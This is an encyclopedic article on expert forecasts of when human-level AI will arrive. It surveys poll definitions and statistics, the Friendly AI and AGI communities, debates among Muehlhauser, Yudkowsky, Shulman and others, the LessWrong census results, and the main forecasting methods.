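# Expert Forecasts of When Human-Level AI Will Arrive, from the Friendly AI Community to the Surveys of 2026

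## What is being forecast, by whom, and how opinions are collected

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence, which specialists call timelines, are estimates of when machines will match people at intellectual work, or at work of every kind. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. The systematic collection of timelines dates to the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Pollsters have since surveyed conference audiences, thousands of published AI researchers, people who fear what such machines might do, and people who forecast elections and wars as a pastime or a profession. The answers are hard to compare, partly because the pollsters did not all ask about the same kind of machine.

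### What counts as human-level

The research group AI Impacts lists the wordings in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). Michie asked about a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". A 2005 poll concerned machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain", and one at a 2009 AGI conference concerned machines that could pass the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation. None of these wordings is very precise. Some people take the Turing test to mean only holding a normal chat, and "human-level" doesn't specify whether the machine may cost a thousand times what a person does.

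*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom left "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of the questionnaire because those terms were associated with particular camps and might have put off everyone else. One expert still replied that he could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have defined "most".

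In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is now the usual meaning, but in polls from before 2016 HLMI refers to an easier target.

Two newer definitions matter for the 2026 forecasts. In February 2026, leading AI safety researchers answered a question that set the threshold at AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares machines with very good professionals at non-physical work.

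| | HLMI (since 2016) | Over 90% of roles | 90th-percentile professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every task | More than 90% of job roles in the 2025 economy | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | A professional better than 90% of colleagues in 2025 |
| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
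| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Must it be on sale? | No | No | Yes |

A system that works only through a computer might outperform nine in ten workers in every desk occupation, including law, accounting and programming, on 95% of their desk tasks, be available for anyone to buy, and cost twice as much to run as paying the human. It would be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It would not be HLMI, because it could not wire a house and would cost too much, and it would fail the 90% test on cost alone. If it also had cheap, capable robots and cost a tenth as much to run, but was hopeless at one desk job, such as negotiating treaties, it would pass the 90% test but fail the other two definitions, which allow no exceptions among desk occupations. Either of the two newer definitions could therefore be met first, because neither is simply a stricter version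 of the other.

Since 2016 the large researcher surveys have also included a question on the full automation of labour. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour is the point when this is true of all occupations. For both questions, respondents had to disregard work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

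Respondents have not placed the two milestones close together, though one would expect them to, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 paper on the later surveys, that they do not know why. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) guess that people may picture physical handling when they think of a surgeon's job but not when they think of "tasks", or that they may shift from considering whether machines could do the job to considering whether anyone would let them.

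That slide is common outside surveys too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and separates three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products include it; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Some definitions use economic results instead of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists two: $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world output.

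The best definition of HLMI depends on what one wants to know. In a 2016 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser proposed defining it by a set of adjustable criteria. His own version was a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, as well as the median worker in each, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. Someone interested in unemployment would lower the cost limit to human wages and might require only 70% of occupations. Someone afraid of losing control of AI would choose a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, require 90th-percentile skill, and ignore cost. Muehlhauser also pointed out that a machine that has only just reached human level in the last occupation on the list will probably be far beyond it in most of the others.

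AGI is already here if the definition is lenient enough. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester announced that the AI model Astra met a definition the firm had published thirteen months before. That definition is the first of four stages on Forrester's own scale.

### Probabilities, years and medians

Most polls since 2009 have asked for probabilities, because a single answer such as "2045" doesn't show how sure the person is. A person's forecast can be drawn as a curve, called a cumulative distribution, that shows the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. The curve starts near zero today and rises over time. Pollsters usually ask for three points on it.

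Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. She is then giving a 40% chance to arrival between 2030 and 2045, 40% to arrival in the 45 years after that, and 10% to arrival after 2090 or never. Her median is 2045, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. She isn't predicting that AGI will arrive in 2045, and the single year she considers most likely could be much earlier.

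A group has a median as well, and it is a different thing. Take five people:

| Person | Year of 50% chance | Chance of AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2031 | 80% |
| B | 2036 | 65% |
| C | 2045 | 50% |
| D | 2070 | 20% |
| E | 2150 | 5% |

The group's median forecast is 2045, which is C's 50% year and the middle of the five. The mean is 2066. If E changes his 50% year to 2500, the mean rises to 2136 but the median doesn't change. Müller and Bostrom explain that means run late in this kind of poll because nobody can name a year that has already passed, while their form accepted anything up to the year 5000. The form also had a box for "never", and they left those answers out of their averages, which can make the median earlier. If E ticks "never", the median stays at 2045 if the pollster counts him as the latest of the five, but falls to between 2040 and 2041 if the pollster drops him.

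The large surveys since 2016 use a third method. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves year by year, and found the year when the average reached 50%. In the example, the average for 2045 is 44%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% somewhat later than the group's median. A headline such as "researchers give a 50% chance by year X" can come from either calculation.

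Neither figure shows how far apart A and E are. Published charts often have a shaded band around the combined curve. Grace and colleagues caution that this band narrows when more people respond, whether or not their views have come any closer, so a narrow band can easily be mistaken for agreement.

There are two ways to get points on a person's curve. A fixed-probability question asks for the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. A fixed-year question asks how likely the event is within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2026, the woman above would answer the first with 2030, 2045 and 2090, and the second with perhaps 28%, 51% and 82%. All six points lie on one curve, and for a perfectly consistent person the choice of question would make no difference.

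Real respondents are not consistent in this way. They give later dates when asked fixed-year questions, and surveys since 2016 have measured the difference. This is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers even though the content is the same. Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate forecast. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents one form and some the other, and averaged the results.

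Some older polls asked when human-level AI would come without mentioning probability, and AI Impacts finds it unclear whether the answers mean the year by which respondents thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. Many questions are also conditional. For HLMI, Müller and Bostrom and the surveys since 2016 told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who sees a serious chance of a major war disrupting science should therefore expect HLMI later, all things considered, than the date she gives in such a survey.

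### Four groups of forecasters

AI scientists at large are the people who publish AI research, mostly on problems narrower than general intelligence. To survey them, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the hundred most-cited living authors in the field and to the members of the Greek AI association. Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone with a recent paper at certain leading venues, starting with two venues and expanding to six by 2023.

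The AGI community formed among researchers who thought that the AI field had given up on its original goal. Its chief organiser was Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies. In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he recalled that around 2002 he began to gather chapters for a book on what he privately called "real AI". He wanted a less provocative title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (They later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing.) The finished book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence "in the short term". A small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 led to yearly conferences from 2008. The first, AGI-08 in Memphis, drew more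 than 130 people, according to its organisers. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many AI researchers had shared these ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations.

The Friendly AI community cared less about building such a machine than about what it would do. Its oldest institution is the Singularity Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, grew around MIRI. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, was also close to MIRI. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. MIRI described the research problem as making sure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and stay that way.

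These two communities shared people from early on. Bruce Klein, who organised the Bethesda workshop with Goertzel, worked for both Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute. Goertzel sent his 2007 *ANNOUNCEMENT* of the Memphis conference to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. In 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted the AGI conference in Oxford, alongside a meeting on the risks of AGI. Goertzel also advised MIRI, though he told Muehlhauser, then its director, that MIRI might be framing the problem too narrowly. The Friendly AI side also did much of the polling. Müller, Bostrom and Grace all had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute when they ran surveys, so AI scientists were often answering questions from people known to be concerned about the subject.

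Practised forecasters are the newest group. The term *superforecaster* comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, and means someone with an exceptional record on questions that have since been settled. The term is now used more loosely, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies often use "superforecaster level" to mean the pooled judgement of several experts, not the skill of one. Other practised forecasters use Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of hundreds of people, or work in small teams such as Samotsvety. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks superforecasters and AI experts the same questions.

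*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the strengths and weaknesses of these groups. AI researchers know the technology, but a researcher can publish for years on a single type of algorithm without learning to judge where the whole field is going. Superforecasters are good at forecasting, but they earned their records on political and economic events a few months or years away, and that skill may not carry over to something without precedent. Samotsvety's members know more about AI than most superforecasters, but they are also more likely to have joined because they already thought AI was important.

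## The 2014 claim that human-level AI was two to six decades away

In *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014), a short LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that policy-makers and research funders would begin to respond to the dangers of AGI as the technology grew more sophisticated and as more prestigious AI scientists began to "publicly acknowledge that AI is plausibly only 2-6 decades away". Counted from 2014, that range is 2034 to 2074.

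The range is what Muehlhauser expected scientists to say, not a survey result or, strictly speaking, his own forecast. But he used the word "acknowledge", so he evidently thought the range was at least defensible. He gave no probability for it and did not define "AI", so it doesn't correspond exactly to HLMI or any other survey definition. He also wrote that there was a "worryingly non-negligible chance" of AGI arriving out of nowhere, since a single breakthrough can speed up a computation by 20 orders of magnitude. One commenter objected that the first serious attempt at an algorithm for almost anything brings a huge speedup, and that this rarely matters to the economy, because if it did someone would have made the attempt sooner.

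### Where the range may have come from

Muehlhauser did not cite a source for the range. Its most likely basis is his article from a year earlier, MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which reviewed the available ways of forecasting AI and found none reliable. Most surveys had sampled enthusiasts at conferences. Hardware improved predictably, but AI also needs software, and he knew of no equally steady trend in software, except perhaps in computer chess.

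Chess did give him one good case for following a trend instead of asking people. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. One of the 43 named the correct year, 1997. Twenty-eight named a later year, including 11 who named 2010 or after, and one said never. Forecasters who extended the trend in playing strength were almost exactly right.

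He had no such trend for AI as a whole, and he thought the missing piece was probably mathematical insight, whose timing is hard to predict. As an example, he cited the mathematician David Hilbert, who predicted in the 1920s the order in which three famous problems would be solved. Within a few years, mathematicians solved the one Hilbert expected to take longest, while the Riemann hypothesis, which he expected to be solved first, was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

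Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away (before 2043), or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away (after 2113). He thought this constrained his forecast quite a lot, but it still allows someone to give AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2043, or a 60% chance of arriving after 2113. A forecast of two to six decades is compatible with his position but doesn't follow from it.

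The range fits the polls better. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a LessWrong post, has a table of polls in which most medians fall between 2030 and 2050, though a 2005 poll has a median of 2085. Muehlhauser believed that enthusiasts had made many of these dates earlier. That may be why his range extends to 2074, but he never explained it.

The scale mattered more for his purposes than the exact years. The MIRI article opens with a 2009 conversation in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him than several decades. People could leave the problem to their distant descendants if Aaronson was right, but they needed to start work on it now if AI was decades away.

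### The projection Muehlhauser was answering

Muehlhauser was replying to Yudkowsky, who had criticised the common assumption that some striking event will make everyone see the truth and then support the speaker's preferred policy. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the hope that, as AI improved, everyone would realise that real AI was coming and start to take Friendly AI seriously.

Yudkowsky instead expected most people to see the latest breakthrough as one more press release, like those about Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess or Watson winning at *Jeopardy!*. People who already talked about robot overlords or how special humans are would keep doing so. People would use worries about unemployment to argue for what they already wanted, such as a basic income. A few more scientists might conclude that superintelligence was coming, but he didn't expect them to handle the idea any better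 than those who already thought so, such as Goertzel. People in power would cite the breakthrough to support policies that already had political backing. He compared this to members of the US Congress, who kept worrying about high inflation even after the Federal Reserve had created a great deal of money and high inflation hadn't followed.

Muehlhauser agreed with much of this about the general public but disagreed about scientists and officials. He expected AI scientists to think better about the problem once more of them saw it as practical rather than remote and abstract. He expected policy-makers to then respond as they had to ozone depletion by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1970s, to global warming in the late 1980s and to synthetic biology in the 2010s. He thought this would take longer with AGI, which is harder to forecast and philosophically trickier. He contrasted it with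 a nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had ever been tempted to say would become more moral as it grew.

Muehlhauser expected governments and industry leaders to know that AGI was coming but still fail to fund the necessary work or coordinate well enough, because AGI invites arms races. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions he compiled with two MIRI interns, he answered "probably not" to the question of whether the world's elites would manage the creation of AI "just fine". Yudkowsky also expected policy to fall short, but because he thought too few people would take the problem seriously.

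His precedents were also weaker than he made them sound. Jonah Sinick had examined several historical cases at Muehlhauser's request for MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), which called climate change a poor guide. Its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have little personal reason to act, whereas AGI would threaten them too. On CFCs, Sinick had summarised the first hundred pages of one book. He thought the case might be an example of a surprisingly swift response, but he had not studied it enough to say. A commenter on the 2014 post asked what the developments in synthetic biology were and how anyone had responded to them.

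Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis the most instructive case. The crisis hurt many people in positions of power, yet they failed to prevent it, partly because no particular agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully.

### The argument in the comments

Mark Friedenbach, a Bitcoin developer who considered AGI his long-term field, thought Muehlhauser's range was far too late. In the comments on *Will AGI surprise the world?* he put AGI one to two decades away (2024 to 2034), or two to five years away (2016 to 2019) if a well-funded project started at once.

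Friedenbach had estimated this the way an engineer schedules a project. He chose a design, listed the missing parts, worked out which depended on which, and added up the time for the longest chain. He started from OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, which gives many narrow AI programs a common format for their data and code so that the system can inspect and modify itself. He estimated five years for a design of this kind if money were no object, and two years for his own simplified version. He refused to publish that version because, if he was right, it would be a blueprint for the destruction of humankind.

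One reader replied that few others took this position, even among forum members already concerned about AGI. At least one commenter shared Friedenbach's timeline, but not his faith in OpenCog. Another guessed the 2070s and admitted that he also hoped for that date, because it would leave him time to contribute. Friedenbach called 2070 "a crazy late date" because he expected direct simulation of a human brain to be feasible by the 2030s or 2040s.

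The most detailed objections came from people with technical backgrounds. A computer scientist who had recently been in a PhD programme in machine learning and language processing called 20 years "on the very soon end of plausible" and two to five years impossible at any level of funding. The largest knowledge bases of the time, such as Google's, held an enormous amount of shallow knowledge but worked poorly for anything that required a complex model of the world. Another critic asked whether Friedenbach's system could write FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, from a description in English. This critic thought 20 years was "the bare minimum" for a machine that could program as well as a human.

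The critic was too pessimistic on that last point. Twelve years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But Friedenbach was wrong about how it would happen. His design had no language component, because he expected the machine to work out human language by itself at a late stage. One person who replied to him predicted that progress on language would eventually solve the hardest problems, and the systems that now write code did grow out of models trained on huge quantities of text. Friedenbach's shorter forecast is hard to score because it depended on somebody funding a project like his, and his longer one runs until 2034.

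Much of the thread was about how to forecast AI. A reader asked Friedenbach whether he thought he could predict AI better than AI researchers could, since to an outsider his opinion should count for about as much as any one researcher's. Friedenbach answered that asking researchers, himself included, was "probably the worst way to get an answer here", and cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. He recommended learning the field, trying to build something, asking researchers which problems remained unsolved, and then forming one's own view. The reader replied that if several people did all this, the average of their answers would probably be more accurate than his own.

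Friedenbach agreed that this was a reasonable expectation, but said that AI researchers had presumably gone through the same exercise, and their predictions had still been poor. This is a fair point against averaging, which cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. It counts equally against Friedenbach, because if studying the field doesn't make people good at predicting it, his own studies give nobody else a reason to believe him.

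His real evidence was private, a design he was sure would work. One commenter suggested sending it in confidence to a few long-standing members of the forum. If even one of them was convinced, the others would have some reason to change their estimates. Without a review of this kind, readers had only his word that the design would work, and several said so.

### What Hinton and Bengio said, and what governments did

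The scientists Muehlhauser was waiting for gave their estimates in 2023, and most of them fell outside his range of two to six decades. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He no longer believed that estimate, which was within Muehlhauser's range. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, lists his new estimate as 5 to 20 years, held without much confidence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, gave the same 5 to 20 years as a 95% confidence interval for superhuman intelligence.

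Counted from 2023, both estimates run from 2028 to 2043, which overlaps with the first decade of Muehlhauser's window. But a scientist who thought in 2023 that AI was "2-6 decades away" would have meant 2043 to 2083, which shares only the year 2043 with those estimates. Bengio's target was also more demanding than human-level AI, so he can't have expected human-level AI any later.

Others in the same list gave similarly early forecasts. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave an 80% chance of human-level AI within 13 years. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and usually a sceptic, expected it to take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. The compilers of the AISafety.info list warn that their choice of sources may be biased, and people who find AI urgent are more likely to publish a date. Still, more prestigious scientists did say such things in public, which is all that Muehlhauser's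 prediction required.

In 2014, one commenter expected that once AGI was near, experts would converge on a fixed date instead of giving the usual "15-20 years in the future". They had not converged by 2023. In a discussion that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who had all studied the question closely, gave median forecasts of 2027, 2036 and 2073 for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did).

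Governments responded within months. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test such models, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Muehlhauser had forecast roughly this response, but it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed to it, because politicians had been able to try the technology themselves since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

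He was also right that responding would be easier than coordinating. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The next month, at a follow-up summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the several bills its members had proposed to regulate the most capable models.

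Yudkowsky was wrong to think that only the same small group would worry. He was more accurate in doubting that worry would lead people to the policy he wanted. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, but no government has adopted one.

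## Estimates from within the Friendly AI community before 2014

Members of the Friendly AI community never agreed on a timeline. Muehlhauser's estimate of two to six decades was one of many, and the dates members named between 1996 and 2014 ranged from 2005 to beyond 2150. Even at the Singularity Institute, which had a handful of researchers, Yudkowsky was surprised in 2013 to learn how late one colleague expected AI to arrive.

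### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote the essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people take over technological progress and greatly accelerate it. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, the essay put the Singularity in 2021, based on a projection of computer speeds and a simple model of machines designing faster machines.

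In the model, computer speed doubles after every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed in the model becomes infinite four years after the first human-level machine.

In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a "seed AI", a program that improves its own design until it far surpasses people. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, which gave him a reason to hurry. By 2001 he had a "target date" of 2005 and thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it with a hundred million dollars a year in funding. He added that the Singularity Institute would like to finish by about 2008.

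The 2005 date was therefore a goal, and it depended on money Yudkowsky never received. His actual guess in those years was that the Singularity would arrive between 2008 and 2015. When he wanted a safer range, he widened it to 2005 to 2020, which he thought the Singularity was unlikely to fall outside, but it had not arrived by the end of 2020. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share.

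### Legg's curve

Shane Legg's 2009 forecast, which he expressed as a probability curve, has held up better. His most likely year for AGI was 2025, but his expected year, the average of all years weighted by their probability, was 2028. *AGI coming to humanity in 2028*, an article on the stock-trading site Moomoo, describes the curve as log-normal. Such a curve rises steeply and falls slowly, which suits an event that can't happen in the past but could happen very late. The slow decline makes the average later than the peak.

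Legg's forecast peaks 16 years after 2009 and has an average of 19 years. A log-normal curve with that peak and average has its median at about 18 years, or 2027. It gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2021 and a 10% chance of arriving after about 2037. Legg's own chart is similar, judging by the news site AIgazine, which describes it as passing 50% in the late 2020s.

Legg expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, which would make algorithms that could exploit them increasingly valuable. He had also looked at what remained to be done in neuroscience and AI. He repeated the forecast in 2011, barring something like a nuclear war, and again in 2012. He has kept the same year ever since, though for an easier target. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, that target is an agent that can do the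 cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

Some LessWrong members gave Legg's date extra weight because he thought AGI could be dangerous, which they took to make wishful thinking less likely. A sceptic asked why almost every mainstream scientist seemed unaware of a large chance of AGI within 15 years, if that estimate was reasonable. He put the probability that they had all missed something so striking at about 5%. His opponent thought the chance of early arrival mattered more than the median date. He argued that even with a median of 2050, a 15% chance of runaway AI before 2020 would call for urgent work.

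### Disagreement at the Singularity Institute

Around the same time, someone who worked with the Singularity Institute told a recent visitor that most of its long-serving people expected AI 15 to 20 years later than he and one colleague did. He said everyone there still worried that AI would arrive soon, even if they thought it unlikely.

The visitor didn't consider a gap of 15 to 20 years large. The first man replied that doom in 15 years and doom in 35 years were very different prospects. The visitor had started with a much later estimate. He moved it earlier because he learned that the others had already allowed for the general unreliability of such predictions, and that he had overestimated how much information it takes to specify a mind.

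A larger disagreement emerged in January 2013 in the comments on *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*, a LessWrong post by ahartell. Suozzi had died at 23, and donors had helped pay to freeze her brain in case future technology could revive her. One commenter mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked at the Singularity Institute, pointed to the poor record of such predictions, and another member asked Shulman for his own estimate.

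Shulman put his median for "loosely human-level AI" near the end of the century, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress. He called the estimate neither stable nor solid and said he would change it a lot if people with proven records in technological forecasting studied the question and disagreed.

Yudkowsky found this "enormously optimistic", since he expected the arrival of AI to be a disaster. He wrote that if he believed it, he would spend nearly all his time and money on launching the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and would write about Friendly AI mainly for his successors. He called Shulman the "first halfway-sane person" he had heard give a median of 2100. Shulman objected that he had said only "near the end of the century". When Yudkowsky asked him in person, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

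Yudkowsky named no date of his own, but he listed what he would have to conclude if AGI took until 2120 without a great catastrophe. Computer chips would have almost stopped improving by the 2020s or early 2030s. Academic AI would have stagnated, and so would the machine learning used in finance, unless its methods stayed secret or never generalised. Hopes for nanotechnology would have been far too high, the world economy would have slowed, and regulation would have held back biotechnology indefinitely.

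Shulman thought several of these things were likely anyway. Chip features were due to reach the size of atoms within 10 to 20 years, which would end the main source of faster computers. Populations in rich countries were shrinking. Genetic engineering might produce cleverer researchers, but developing it, adopting it widely and waiting for the children to grow up would take until the last quarter of the century.

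He also argued from AI's history of 60 years of work and steadily cheaper computing. He saw no sign that big innovations in games, speech, vision or navigation were coming much faster than before. Projecting those trends, he expected machines to need decades to match people even on many tasks far short of general intelligence. This was too slow for at least two of his examples, since by 2017 AI had matched people on standard tests of image classification and speech transcription.

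Another member, Joshua Fox, was puzzled that the institute's researchers hadn't compared estimates and agreed on one long before. Yudkowsky replied that he had not heard Shulman's figure before and that it fell outside the range he thought they shared. Shulman said they had discussed timelines "to this effect" the previous year.

### The LessWrong census

Shulman's date would have been unremarkable on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum. In 2011, two years before the exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander ran a census of the forum's readers that asked for the year by which the Singularity was as likely as not to have happened. The median answer was 2080.

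| Census | People who took it | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Under 200 | 2067 | Not available |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050–2150 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2090 | 2060–2150 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 2060–2150 |

One person's guess of the year 100,000 had raised the 2009 mean to 9899, so Alexander relied on medians.

The median moved 23 years later between 2009 and 2014, and nobody established why. Some readers suspected that an earlier question in the 2011 census, which mentioned the year 2100, had influenced the answers. Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and reports in *2011 Survey Results* that this made no significant difference. The wording also changed. The early forms did not specify how to count the chance that the Singularity would never happen, which can greatly affect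 some people's answers. On one reading, someone who gives "never" a 40% chance must name the year by which the total chance of a Singularity reaches 50%, or five-sixths of the remaining 60%. From 2012 the form asked people to assume that the Singularity would happen at some point, which should have made their answers earlier, but the answers became later.

A change in the readership is a more plausible explanation. A commenter analysed the 2011 data and found that people with stronger ties to the forum, measured by their time there, their reading and the votes they had received, gave earlier dates. An influx of casual readers could therefore have made the median later even if nobody changed their mind.

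The census is a poor guide to what people working on Friendly AI thought. Only 42 of the 1,503 respondents in *2014 Survey Results* worked in AI, and more than a third read the forum without an account. More than a fifth gave no usable date. The Singularity is also a more extreme event than human-level AI, so a respondent could reasonably expect it to come later.

### How members arrived at their dates

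The oldest method is to estimate the computing power of the human brain and project when computers will match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work the community knew well, put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and concluded that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but without producing human-level AI. In 2000 Nick Bostrom argued more cautiously, from hardware trends and the prospect of copying or learning from the brain, that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI before 2050.

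The method assumes that software will follow once the hardware is fast enough. One LessWrong member defended this by arguing that any software problem becomes easy with enough computing power. The member suggested that researchers could combine rough models of brain circuits, put them in a simulated world full of puzzles, and let evolution find something intelligent. Another member replied that public-key cryptography makes it easy to create problems that even enormous amounts of hardware can't solve. This refutes the claim that any software problem becomes easy, but it doesn't show that creating intelligence is one of the exceptions.

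A second argument is that the brain proves general intelligence is possible. If every other approach fails, engineers can scan a brain in detail and run a copy, called an emulation or upload, on a computer. The date when this becomes possible would then be an upper bound on the arrival of human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers doubted forecasts based on hardware because the algorithms looked hard. In 2010 he used emulation and evolution's success in producing intelligence to argue that AI should be feasible within centuries, and he guessed that it would more likely than not arrive this century.

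Yudkowsky relied on the same idea when he told Shulman that he expected uploads before 2100. Kaj Sotala, another member, described a possible route through brain implants, which scientists had already built to replace parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. If these became routine, they could also record the activity around them, which would help researchers work out the rest of the brain, perhaps starting with a cat's.

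Shulman replied that such an upper bound is uncertain. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute had simulated the arrival of emulation many times with different assumptions, and his results spread widely around 2075. Sandberg was also unsure when neuroscience would produce a good enough model of the brain. Shulman added that this difficulty is correlated with the difficulty of AI, so emulation may be late in the cases where it is needed as a fallback. Anyone who fully accepted Sandberg's distribution and counted an emulation as human-level AI should have a median no later than about 2075, because some other method might succeed first. Shulman's median of 2083 implies that he discounted the distribution somewhat.

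Others tried to list the missing pieces and estimate how long each would take, as Friedenbach did in 2014. This method assumes that the list is complete and that insights arrive at a predictable rate. Peter Voss, who ran an AGI company, said in 2007 that AGI was less than ten years away, and probably less than five, because other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes. One LessWrong member pointed out that Voss had something to sell. Shulman suggested a useful check on such estimates, asking how much of the remaining distance the field had covered in each of the previous two decades.

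Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen avoided such judgements altogether in a 2013 paper. According to AI Impacts, they proposed modelling the wait for a clear sign that human-level AI is imminent with a Pareto distribution, under which a longer wait so far implies a longer wait to come. In the model's simplest form, if the field has already gone 60 years without a sign, the chance that it will still have none after *t* years in total is 60/*t*. This falls to one half at 120 years, which gives a median of 2073. It also gives a 10% chance of a sign by about 2020 and a 10% chance of waiting more than 500 years. The model is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the median date depends almost entirely on the choice of formula and of a starting year for the field.

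### Yudkowsky's case against dating AGI

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that people can foresee that AGI will come but hardly ever when. He wrote the argument as an imaginary dialogue in which he debates Moravec in 1988, when the real Yudkowsky was eight. AGI is predictable in the long run, he argued, because brains prove it possible and people keep working on it and making progress. The date depends on three things:

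- how much computing power is available;
- how much people know about building minds;
- how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of that knowledge.

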